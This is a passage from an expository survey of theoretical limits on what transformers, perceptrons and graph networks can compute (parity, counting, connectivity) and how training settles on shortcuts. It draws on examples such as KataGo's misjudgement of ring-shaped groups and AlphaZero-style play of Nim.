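When n is even, the size of this difference is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a weight that can have any positive value. With c = 1, the difference is about 0.015 for 10 tokens, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 50.4%. For 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.0000015 and the probability is 50.00004%, which a 16-bit number would round to exactly one half. When Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, it made no errors, but the probability it gave the right answer fell towards 50% as the strings got longer, as Hahn's proof predicts. Both results are correct because Hahn's proof limits how far the probability can be from 50%, while accuracy depends only on which side of 50% it falls.

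Layer normalisation, a standard component, can restore the confidence. It divides each list of numbers by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is exactly zero, normalisation scales any difference, however small, up to full size, and Hahn's assumption of limited magnification no longer holds. In practice, designers always set ε above zero. With the common value of 0.00001, one normalisation can magnify a difference by at most about 316, so Hahn's bound applies again.

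The position value i/n is also unusual. Most language models process text from left to right, so a token has no access to the final length. Later constructions removed this requirement but added others, such as hard attention or ε = 0. The four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues needs none of these, because it uses ordinary attention, no layer normalisation and position information that does not depend on the length. It works whether or not tokens can use information from later ones.

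Like the earlier network, this one finds the position whose number equals the count. Its attention scores are much higher at that position than anywhere else, so the output stays close to +1 for even strings and −1 for odd ones, whatever their length. This does not contradict Hahn's result, because the position information here grows with the position. One of its entries is i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at position 1,000. The attention scores grow with it, so the bound A in the first step of Hahn's argument does not exist.

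This construction instead needs high precision. For strings with many ones, the proof guarantees a gap on the order of n⁶ between neighbouring scores, but the terms in those scores are on the order of n⁹. At 1,000 bits, the guaranteed gap is roughly a billionth of the size of those terms, and a 16-bit number holds at most three or four significant digits.

Such weights are hard to find by training. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings and could not train a transformer to compute parity, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that transformers easily learn the separate steps of a simple parity construction but not their combination.

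### Which counting properties a transformer can express

Many useful questions about counts, such as whether a text has more positive than negative words, are easier than parity because they compare numbers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can express every counting property that consists of polynomial inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The construction uses ordinary attention and no position information.

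The main difficulty is multiplication, which they carry out by averaging twice. Suppose the question is whether As make up less than 1/√2 of a string, or equivalently whether 2a² < n², where a is the number of As and n is the length of the string. (This leaves out an end marker that the construction also uses.) With 7 As among 10 tokens, the first layer gives every position the value 0.7. This value stays the same at positions with an A and becomes zero at the others. The next layer averages again to get 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49, which is below 0.5, so the answer is yes. A polynomial of degree r needs at most r attention layers.

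Parity is not a property of this kind, because it changes every time the count increases by one. A polynomial can change sign only as often as its degree allows, so a finite combination of polynomials changes its answer only finitely often. Sälzer and colleagues prove that transformers without position information cannot express parity if each head averages equally over its highest-scoring positions and every token can use information from all the others. This limit does not apply to the constructions of Chiang and Cholak and of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because their position information marks each position as odd or even.

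These properties also seem easy to learn. In one set of experiments, networks had to decide whether the number of Bs in a string was at most the k-th power of the number of As, for k from 1 to 5. After training on strings of up to 500 symbols, the best networks were right at least 99% of the time on new strings of the same lengths and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols.

The construction of Sälzer and colleagues gives each symbol its own entry, as the histogram solution does, and adds further dimensions for the terms of the polynomial. It therefore always has at least as many dimensions as symbols, so it does not contradict the finding of Yehudai and colleagues that counting fails as the vocabulary grows.

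The table lists the assumptions behind the main results.

| Result | Layers | Position information | Layer normalisation | Weights and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn: confidence on parity falls to chance | any fixed number | bounded | none, or ε above zero | bounded weights, unlimited precision |
| Rajaraman and colleagues: k heads fail on k + 1 bits | one, attention only | any | none | no limit on either |
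| Kozachinskiy and colleagues: parity impossible | one | any | none | no limit on either |
| Chiang and Cholak: parity with a shrinking margin | two | i/n, so the length must be known | optional; ε = 0 restores confidence | precision must grow with length |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues: parity with a steady margin | four | grows with the position | none | precision must grow with length |
| Yehudai and colleagues: exact counts if d is at least m | one | must reveal the length | none | enough precision for counts up to n |
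| Sälzer and colleagues: all polynomial comparisons of counts | up to the degree of the polynomial | none | none | digits grow with the logarithm of the length |

Precision matters especially for the positive results, and real hardware offers a fixed number of digits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that transformers with fixed precision are equivalent to a restricted logic. Formulas in this logic can test, for example, whether a symbol occurs at least three times, but they can't subtract one count from another because they have no negative coefficients. This rules out even a majority vote that works across all lengths. Up to any chosen maximum length, however, the restricted logic can express everything that a version with subtraction can.

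### From the theorems to a deployed model

With fixed weights and fixed numerical precision, a deployed language model cannot compute parity reliably on strings of every length in a single forward pass. But it also has a maximum input length, so it never has to handle every length. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly up to that length, although the layers, heads or weights it needs grow with the maximum. The same reasoning applies to Go, because a board never has more than 361 points.

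Hahn's proof does not give a useful estimate of how long an input must be before dilution becomes a problem. It bounds the final change by H^L · C^(2L) · D/n for L layers with H heads each, where D is the size of the change at the input. The factor C is 2·(1 + e^(2A) + K), where K is the most that the processing between averages can magnify a difference. Even with one head, A = 1 and K = 1, C is about 19. For thirty layers, the number in front of D/n is then about 10⁷⁶, so the bound guarantees a small change only for inputs too long for any computer to store. Dilution may start at much shorter lengths, but measurements would be needed to show this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such theorems, calls linking them to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

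The threshold for counting is also hard to apply directly to language models. Their vocabularies are typically many times larger than their embedding dimension, so they cannot keep an exact histogram of every possible token. But counting one word in a paragraph doesn't require a full histogram. The model only has to separate that word from the others, and a model with several layers can do this in ways that the one-layer results do not cover.

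All of these limits apply to a single forward pass. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with ordinary attention can in principle carry out any computation if it can write a chain of thought of any length.

The proofs make the architectural view convincing for very long inputs and very small networks, but not for failures on short inputs. In the construction of Rajaraman and colleagues, a single layer with 20 heads and 23 dimensions can compute the parity of 20 bits exactly. If a model with dozens of layers gets this wrong, the cause is probably what it learned.

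## The view that architecture sets the limit: connectivity and cycles

Counting and parity depend only on how many symbols of each kind an input contains, but connectivity and cycles depend on how the items are linked, which can differ between two inputs with the same totals. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved the best-known early limit on what neural networks can compute about connectivity. The book's cover shows two maze-like spirals, one drawn as a single curve and the other as two. Through a small window, both look like parallel stripes with an occasional bend, so a viewer has to trace a line to tell which is which.

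### Adding up local evidence

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. It has a layer of detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 depending on part of an image. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert first considered detectors that each cover only a small area. Their proof needs just four figures, such as these:

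```
      A                  B                  C                  D
┌────────────      ────────────┐      ┌───────────┐      ─────────────
└───────────┐      ┌───────────┘      └───────────┘      ┌───────────┐
────────────┘      └────────────      ─────────────      └───────────┘
  one piece          one piece          two pieces         two pieces
```

Each figure has three long lines, with one bridge at the left end and one at the right. If the lines are long enough, no detector covers both ends. The detectors near the left end contribute some total L₁ when the bridge joins the upper two lines, and L₂ when it joins the lower two. Those near the right end contribute R₁ or R₂ in the same way, and all the others contribute the same amount M in every figure. The four scores are therefore

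A = L₁ + R₂ + M, B = L₂ + R₁ + M, C = L₁ + R₁ + M, D = L₂ + R₂ + M,

so A + B always equals C + D. For correct answers, A and B must both exceed the threshold, while C and D must not. Then A + B would be greater than C + D, which is impossible whatever the weights.

In *Weighing Evidence*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky explains the result by describing what happens when the drawings are cut up with scissors. A connected and a disconnected drawing of this kind leave identical heaps of fragments. Figures A and C, for example, each have four corners and two line ends. Drawing such a pair takes care, because small differences reveal which one is connected. *Hiding Figures*, a 2026 blog post, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 needed three attempts to draw one. Its first two spirals had different numbers of line ends, which a perceptron can count.

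Detectors that cover scattered points instead of a small area do not solve the problem. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) proved that no fixed number of points per detector is enough for grids of every size. According to *On Connectedness* (Wang, 2000), the number must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of grid points. A separate detector for every connected pattern would trivially solve the problem for any one grid, but the number of such patterns grows exponentially.

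There is one important exception. Doroudi (2025), in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, points out that a perceptron can detect connectivity if the image is guaranteed to have no holes. The reason is a formula for graphs:

number of pieces − number of independent loops = number of points − number of links

Points and links are local features, so a perceptron can compute the number of points minus the number of links. An open chain of ten points gives 10 − 9 = 1, and closing it into a ring gives 10 − 10 = 0. Local counts can therefore detect a loop in a graph known to be in one piece, or count the pieces of a graph known to have no loops. If both numbers can vary, the counts give only the number of pieces minus the number of loops. The single ring of twenty points has one piece and one loop, and the two rings of ten have two of each, so both give zero.

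Deciding whether an image is connected is much easier for a machine that works step by step. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert describe one that traces the boundaries of the shapes in the image. For a grid of n squares, it needs only slightly more than 2 log₂ n bits of working memory, or about 40 bits for a million squares.

### How far information travels on a Go board

The proof about local detectors covers only a single layer of them. In a convolutional network with many layers, information can travel further with each layer. After L layers with three-by-three windows, the value at a point can depend on a square with 2L + 1 points on each side. On a 19-by-19 Go board, the centre can therefore receive information from every other point after nine layers, while a corner needs 18.

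Suppose stones of one colour form a spiral that starts in a corner and winds inwards with one line of empty points between its turns. It contains 199 stones, so its two ends are 198 links apart. Information travelling in a straight line from the outer end reaches the inner end in ten layers. But if the network checks the connection by passing a mark from stone to stone, it needs 198 layers, or 180 if the mark cuts the 18 corners diagonally. Starting a mark at each end and letting them meet halves these numbers.

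Such a spiral would hardly ever occur in a real game. A square ring ten points wide has 36 stones, and the farthest stones are 18 links apart. A network with 40 convolutional layers could pass a mark all the way round this ring, so distance alone does not explain why a Go program would misjudge it.

Even with information from the whole board, a network's layers must still combine it correctly. A network of unlimited size could store the answer for every possible position, but one of practical size has to carry out some procedure, and passing a mark along the stones is slow.

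### A hexagon and two triangles

Message-passing networks, the most common type of graph neural network, apply the same local updates to graphs of any shape. Each point holds a list of numbers. In each layer, it receives messages from its neighbours and computes a new list. If all points start with the same list, the network cannot tell some graphs apart, however many layers it has.

Colour refinement, also known as the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure, shows why. It starts by giving every point the same colour. In each round, two points get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same mix of colours. The table shows the results for three graphs with six points each.

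| Round | Hexagon | Two separate triangles | Open chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 white | 6 white | 6 white |
| 1 | 6 grey | 6 grey | 4 grey, 2 red (the ends) |
| 2 | 6 grey | 6 grey | 2 grey, 2 red, 2 orange (next to the ends) |
| 3 | no change | no change | no change |

In the hexagon and the triangles, every point always has two neighbours of its own colour, so the procedure never tells the hexagon from the triangles. The open chain differs after one round because its end points have only one neighbour. A message-passing network cannot distinguish more than the procedure does, since points with the same colour have received the same messages. It can therefore distinguish a closed ring from an open chain, but not one ring from two.

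Numbering the points removes this obstacle. Suppose the points are numbered 1 to 6 and each keeps the smallest number it has received so far. After three rounds, every point in the hexagon holds 1, while in the triangles three points hold 1 and three hold 4. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) note that even random starting values make such networks universal, meaning that for any function of a graph, some network of this kind can compute it.

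A convolutional network on a Go board is not limited in this way, because its weights differ by direction and the edges of the board help to mark positions. But the hexagon suggests how a ring could cause errors. A point on a ring receives the same messages as a point on an endless chain. If a network estimated a group's liberties by adding up messages from both directions, it could count the same liberty again each time a message went around the ring. Something like this may happen in KataGo, but the colour-refinement result does not prove it.

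Even when the points are numbered, message passing can require many layers. Sanford and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about deciding whether a chosen set of links connects a graph. For lists of a fixed length, the required depth grows at least roughly as the fourth root of the number of links in the graph. On large graphs, this is much faster than logarithmic growth. A transformer avoids this limit because its tokens can exchange information directly, whether or not the graph links them.

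### What a fixed number of layers can compute

For transformers, the best-known limit on connectivity comes from circuit complexity theory. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

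Parity is in this class. The first layer has one gate that detects at least one 1, another that detects at least two, and so on. The next layer adds their outputs with alternating signs. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The circuit limit therefore does not rule out parity or counting, and transformers that compute parity do exist.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Attention multiplies, adds and divides numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of this in a fixed number of layers. Each transformer layer can therefore be replaced by a fixed number of circuit layers, so the whole transformer is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its embedding dimension grows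 as a power of the input length.

Connectivity in undirected graphs belongs to L, the class of problems that a step-by-step machine can solve with very little memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input size. It is also one of the hardest problems in L, because any other problem in L can be translated into it by simple means. A TC0 circuit for connectivity would therefore give TC0 circuits for everything in L, which is commonly conjectured to be impossible, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025). If the conjecture is true, connectivity lies outside TC0 and no transformer of fixed depth can decide it for graphs of every size, but the argument gives no limit if the conjecture is false.

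Researchers have good reasons to believe the conjecture about connectivity, but well-established conjectures in this field can fail. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that AI models refuted one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Refuting the connectivity conjecture could have equally little practical use, since a circuit of fixed depth might exist but be far too large to build.

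### Doubling the distance

The limit disappears if the number of layers can grow slightly with the size of the graph. The network can then join known paths end to end, doubling their length each time.

The adjacency matrix of a graph is a table with a row and a column for each point. Here the entry A(i, j) is 1 if points i and j are linked or are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Squaring the matrix gives

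A²(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) · A(k, j)

Each term in this sum is 1 if point k is within one link of both i and j. The sum is therefore positive exactly when a path of at most two links joins i and j. Replacing every positive entry with 1 and squaring again shows which pairs are joined by a path of at most four links. Repeating the step extends this to eight links, and so on.

In a chain of nine points, the two ends are eight links apart. The table shows the rows for point 1, at one end, and point 5, in the middle.

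| Squarings | Longest path covered | Row for point 1 | Row for point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 2 links | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 4 links | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 8 links | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

After two squarings, point 1 reaches point 5, and point 5 reaches point 9. The third squaring connects points 1 and 9 through point 5, the only point that can link them at this step. Passing a mark along the chain would take eight rounds instead of three. If the link between points 5 and 6 were missing, no point would connect the two sides, and the entry for points 1 and 9 would stay at 0 however often the matrix was squared.

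The same method distinguishes the single ring of twenty points from the two rings of ten. After four squarings, every entry is 1 for the single ring, while half the entries are still 0 for the two rings.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can carry out this procedure. The input has one token for each pair of points (i, j), followed by blank padding tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). Each squaring takes two layers. In the first, the token for (i, k, j) looks up whether i reaches k and whether k reaches j. In the second, the token for (i, j) checks whether both are true for at least one k. Setting up the tokens and reading off the answer takes another 18 layers, so the construction uses 18 + 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n points, with log₂ n rounded up. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, which averages only over the tokens with the highest score.

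The simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues extends its reach even faster, from one link to three, then nine, then 27. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of the current table, two to compute the scores and one to supply the values, so it can triple the distance. The table below compares the three methods.

| Distance between the two points | Rounds, one link at a time | Rounds of doubling | Rounds of tripling |
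|---|---|---|---|
| 8 links (chain of nine) | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 198 links (spiral on a Go board) | 198 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 million links | 1 million | 20 | 13 |

Whether training finds weights that do this is another matter.

### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

Sanford and colleagues show that logarithmic depth is sufficient and, if the conjecture about telling one ring from two is true, necessary. They compare transformers with a group of computers, as described in the conjecture, that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds. They prove that a transformer can simulate such a group with one layer per round plus one more, and that such a group can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers.

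Logarithmic depth is sufficient because a transformer can imitate the group of computers. Known methods let the computers find all connected parts of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected points. A transformer can therefore do the same with a number of layers proportional to log D. Its embedding dimension has to grow with the graph, but can grow as slowly as any small power of the graph's size.

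The argument for necessity runs in the opposite direction:

1. Suppose a transformer decides connectivity with far fewer than log N layers, where N is the size of the graph.
2. A group of computers imitates it. One computer handles each token, another computes the attention score for each pair of tokens, and others pass the values on.
3. The group can then distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 in far fewer than log N rounds.
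4. This contradicts the conjecture, which in its exact form requires a number of rounds at least proportional to log N.

The hexagon and the two triangles are the smallest case of this task. Here the points are numbered, so they no longer all look alike. The task is still hard because each computer holds only a small part of the ring.

The argument also requires that the number of heads times the embedding dimension grows more slowly than the distances in the graph. Otherwise, a single token could collect the entire graph, and the network that processes that token could solve the problem in one step. The result therefore has little bearing on a language model with thousands of dimensions working on a graph of twenty points. It also does not cover the networks of Ye and colleagues, whose lists have more entries than the graph has points.

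Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extend both halves of the result to cycle detection, which is closely related to connectivity because a link lies on a cycle exactly when its two ends remain connected after the link is removed. Their construction for cycle detection needs logarithmic depth and either additional blank tokens or an embedding dimension that grows slightly faster than the square root of the input size. They also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a single-layer transformer can solve either task only if its number of heads times its embedding dimension grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

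### How slowly the required depth grows

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, doubling the number of points adds only two layers. By their formula, 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. They call the limit at 80 layers practically unbounded, but this applies only to depth, and memory limits the construction to much smaller graphs. It uses one padding token per triple of points, which means about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

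Experiments confirm that adding layers helps a great deal. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers to follow chains of references in strings of 100 letters. Each step goes from the current letter to its previous occurrence, then to the letter after that occurrence. Networks with four layers could follow up to 4 steps, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six up to 16. The trained networks' attention patterns closely matched the doubling method in the proof.

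Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a different task, which amounts to tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. They measured how many rearrangements a network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The curves they fitted to the results give about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and an embedding dimension of 512. Doubling the dimension to 1,024 raises this to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers raises it to over 300. Each doubling of the number of rearrangements took about 4.8 more layers.

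These results weaken the claim that today's transformers are too shallow for small connectivity problems. Supporters of the architectural view can still point out that each doubling takes up layers. A language model also needs layers for other work, such as identifying the points and links in a written description, so it may have far fewer left for squaring than its total depth suggests. Networks whose layers pass information only between neighbours cannot use the doubling method, so their depth must grow with the length of the longest path.

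Some problems are also harder than connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, if another widely held conjecture is true, a network of logarithmic depth cannot compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit or decide whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. For such problems, a slightly deeper network would handle only slightly larger inputs.

A network of fixed depth may work perfectly up to some distance and fail just beyond it. Ye and colleagues prove this for their simplified transformer with L layers. With any non-negative weights, it gives a wrong answer on some graph in which two connected points are 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. With two layers, that distance is ten links. Average accuracy on random graphs may barely reflect this failure, because connected points are rarely far apart in graphs with many links.

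## The view that training stops at a shortcut

Training reduces a network's average error over its examples, and rare inputs hardly affect an average. Suppose a simple rule gives the right answer on every input except one kind, which makes up a share p of the examples. Then

average error = (1 − p) · (error on ordinary inputs) + p · (error on rare inputs)

Once the network has learned the simple rule, the first term is close to zero. The second term still pushes the weights towards the correct algorithm at each step, but the factor p weakens that push. With p = 0.001, a network that gets every rare input wrong still scores 99.9%, and learning the correct algorithm would raise its score by only 0.1 percentage points.

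Supporters of the shortcut view think many blind spots arise this way. The constructions in the last two sections show that the correct algorithm often fits in a network of ordinary size. But it usually needs more layers or more precise weights than the shortcut, which the network can instead use for common patterns. A blind spot can therefore appear even if nothing goes wrong in training, because the shortcut is close to the best solution for the training examples.

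### How a ring could inflate the liberty count

David Wu has given the best-known explanation of this kind for KataGo. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total from one side and passes the result on to the other side, while a second total travels in the opposite direction. As a program, the method looks like this:

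```python
def liberties(stone, came_from=None):
    total = own_liberties(stone)
    for s in linked_stones(stone):
        if s != came_from:                # do not go straight back
            total = total + liberties(s, stone)
    return total
```

The program gives the right count for any group shaped like a tree, which may branch but never links back to itself. (Wu assumes that the network corrects separately for liberties that several stones share.) The program never finishes on a ring. Programmers usually fix this by keeping a list of the stones already visited, which takes extra memory. Wu points out that they easily forget this step too, and that their programs then work on trees but fail on rings.

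In a network, the passing stops at the last layer, so the count on a ring is finite but too high. The table below illustrates this with a ring of 12 stones and an open chain of 12, and its numbers are not measurements of KataGo. Each stone touches one empty point that no other stone touches, so both groups have 12 liberties. Each layer moves the totals one stone further in both directions, so after L layers the total at each stone on the ring is 2L + 1 liberties.

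| Layers | Count at any stone on the ring | Count at the sixth stone of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 12 |
| 18 | 37 | 12 |

The ring and the chain give the same numbers up to the fifth layer. At the sixth layer, the liberty of the stone on the far side of the ring arrives from both directions and is counted twice. In the chain, each total stops growing once the count has reached both ends. After 12 layers, the total at each stone on the ring includes that stone's own liberty three times and every other liberty twice.

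Such an error could reverse a capturing race. If only three of the 12 stones had a liberty, the count after 12 layers would be six or seven instead of three, and the ring would appear to win against a group with five liberties. KataGo errs in the same direction in the cyclic attack, rating a ring as safe until just before the capture.

A network could avoid the error by storing, with each total, some information about where its liberties came from. This would use more of the network's capacity, and every layer would have to learn its own part of the method, because KataGo's layers do not share weights. Wu does not expect trouble with very small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape and it appears in games very often.

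Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, so by this estimate fewer than 57,000 contained such a ring. When a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions, its predictions began to change within two months. Wu takes this as a sign that these positions had been much rarer before.

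Wu was more than 70% confident that the account is right in outline, but thought the details might be wrong. The best evidence for it is the test in which breaking the ring changed KataGo's evaluation. Wu found the same effect when the inner group stayed completely surrounded, and whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside the ring or between it and the inner group. This rules out several other features of these positions as the cause.

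One objection is that KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside, so miscounting cannot fully explain its mistakes. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, and that KataGo's success with them further suggests that the ring matters. The reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't show that the network miscounts liberties rather than making some other mistake. Showing that would require finding the running totals inside the network, and Wu gave no such evidence.

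In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu was more cautious about the cause and described a different rule that also fails on rings. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. The rule of thumb is that this happens when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to the eye. The stones around such an eye are usually linked only through the eye, so the opponent can threaten them separately. On a ring, they are also linked around the rest of the ring, so a group with two apparently false eyes can live. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it also confuses people when they first see it.

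KataGo may use either rule, both or neither. With either rule, local evidence gives the right answer unless the group links back to itself, and the difference shows up in very few games.

### Choosing the training graphs

Researchers can't easily control which positions come up in millions of games of self-play, but they can choose every example in an experiment with graphs. The two-layer transformers of Ye and colleagues had trained on graphs in which each pair of points had an 8% chance of a direct link. They did well on random graphs of 20 points but badly on two separate chains, and equally badly on two separate cliques of ten points (sets of points that are all directly linked to each other).

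In the cliques, any two connected points are direct neighbours, so the table of links that the network receives as input is already the correct answer. A lack of depth therefore cannot explain why the network gets them wrong.

Ye and colleagues traced the error in a simplified transformer. They prove that if renumbering the points of a graph makes no difference to how each layer works, its weights are the sum of two parts. In the simplest case, these parts compute the following scores for points i and j, where A is the adjacency matrix from the previous section:

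path score = Σₖ A(i, k) · A(k, j)

degree score = Σₖ Σₗ A(i, k) · A(l, j) = d(i) · d(j)

The path score counts the points k that are within one link of both i and j. This is the matrix squaring that, when repeated, finds longer and longer paths. The degree score multiplies d(i) by d(j), where d is the number of links at a point plus one, because A counts every point as linked to itself. It counts every pairing of a link from i with a link from j, whether or not the two meet at the same point. The scores on the two test graphs are as follows.

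| Pair of points | Connected? | Path score | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clique | yes | 10 | 100 |
| Different cliques | no | 0 | 100 |
| Neighbours inside one chain | yes | 2 | 9 |
| Inner points of different chains | no | 0 | 9 |

The degree score is useless on these graphs because it is the same for connected and unconnected pairs. It works much better on random graphs, where points with many links are usually connected.

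The network's errors during training determine which of the two parts prevails. Early on, both grow, because both give high scores to pairs that are close together. In one experiment, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps. Later, unconnected pairs weaken the degree part, which wrongly gives them a positive score. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the network's depth strengthen the degree part, because the path part scores them zero and only the degree part can raise their score. If the training data contain many such pairs, the shortcut survives.

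This suggests removing the hardest examples from the training data. Two layers can trace paths of up to nine links. When Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs with no distances longer than that, it solved the two chains of ten points and also improved on the two cliques. In the simplified transformer, including a small share of graphs with distances too long for the network to trace did no harm.

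Training on examples that are too easy also doesn't work. A simplified one-layer transformer can trace paths of up to three links. When the training graphs contained distances of at most two, it learned to handle those but not distances of three. When they contained distances of up to four, it had trouble with three and with the shorter distances. Training worked best when the maximum distance was three.

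One result fits the explanation less well. When the training graphs were not restricted, adding layers did not help. In a graph of 20 points, no two are more than 19 links apart, and three layers should be enough to span 27, so pairs beyond the network's reach cannot be why the deeper networks learned the shortcut. Ye and colleagues conclude from the one-layer experiments that a network also needs examples at the limit of its reach, and graphs of this size have none for a deeper network. This may be right, but they demonstrate it only for very small networks.

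### Learning to search a graph

The experiments in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) use graphs with one-way links and no cycles. The network receives a list of links, a starting point and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the network must search ahead to find the goal.

In random graphs, the lookahead is usually only one or two, and higher values become exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five, although some of its training examples were that hard. The same architecture was almost perfect when trained on data in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and the graphs offered no easy clues to the answer, and it also did well on the random graphs. Only the data had changed, so the architecture could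 not have been the obstacle.

An analysis of the trained network suggests that it had learned a form of the doubling method. For each point, the network keeps a record of other points connected to it by a path, and each layer merges the records of different points. Each merge could double a record's range, but many merges combined smaller records than they could have. Training did not correct this, because the network had more layers than its training graphs required. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond.

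Even with good data, the share of eight-layer networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell almost to zero as the graphs grew (14 training runs per graph size). For graphs of up to 31 points, larger models did not reliably need less training than smaller ones. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs were still difficult.

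The training data in these experiments offered no useful shortcut, so the simplest version of the shortcut view cannot explain the failures. The networks had enough layers for some of these graphs, and a few runs succeeded where others with different random starting weights failed, so the difficulty seems to be in finding the right weights. However, these networks were tiny, some with only 16 dimensions, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* acknowledges that much larger models may behave differently.

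### Parity gives training nothing to build on

Parity is an extreme case of this difficulty. Training improves a network in small steps, and each step has to reduce the error. On random strings, a rule that uses all but one of the bits is right half the time, as often as a rule that uses none. A partial solution therefore doesn't reduce the error, so training can't use the error to find its way to the full solution.

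*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that when a transformer's output depends strongly on many positions of the input, its weights are an isolated point among all possible settings. Small changes to these weights ruin the solution, so training is unlikely to find it and tends to find rules that depend on fewer positions. The transformer that Chiang and Cholak built by hand is an example, because it has to look up exactly the right position. If the input has 500 ones, a 0.2% error in the weight that scales the count shifts the lookup to position 501 and reverses the answer.

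This is a failure of learnability, but it does not involve a shortcut. When the strings are random, there is no simpler rule for the network to learn, and it stays at chance. Real data are rarely random, so a network trained on them may find a rule that works on the common cases.

### Nim: strong play without the rule

The game of Nim combines parity with the self-play training that KataGo uses. Two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, as many as they like, and the player who takes the last counter wins. The solution has been known since 1901. Write each heap in binary and check every column for parity, as in this example with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

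| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | odd | even | even | odd |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in every column. Here the only such move is to take the whole heap of nine. Any move the opponent makes next will leave at least one column with an odd number of ones.

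In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They compared its value output, which predicts who will win, with the exact solution.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

The program's choice of moves worsened in a similar way. With seven heaps, its policy output was hardly better than random, even though the program had improved at beating earlier versions of itself.

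Zhou and Riis give an example of how a program can win without knowing the solution. The game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, and after that neither player can change the outcome, because every move removes exactly one heap. A program that has memorised this opening never loses as the first player. But if the heap of two is still there after some of the single counters have gone, the right move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

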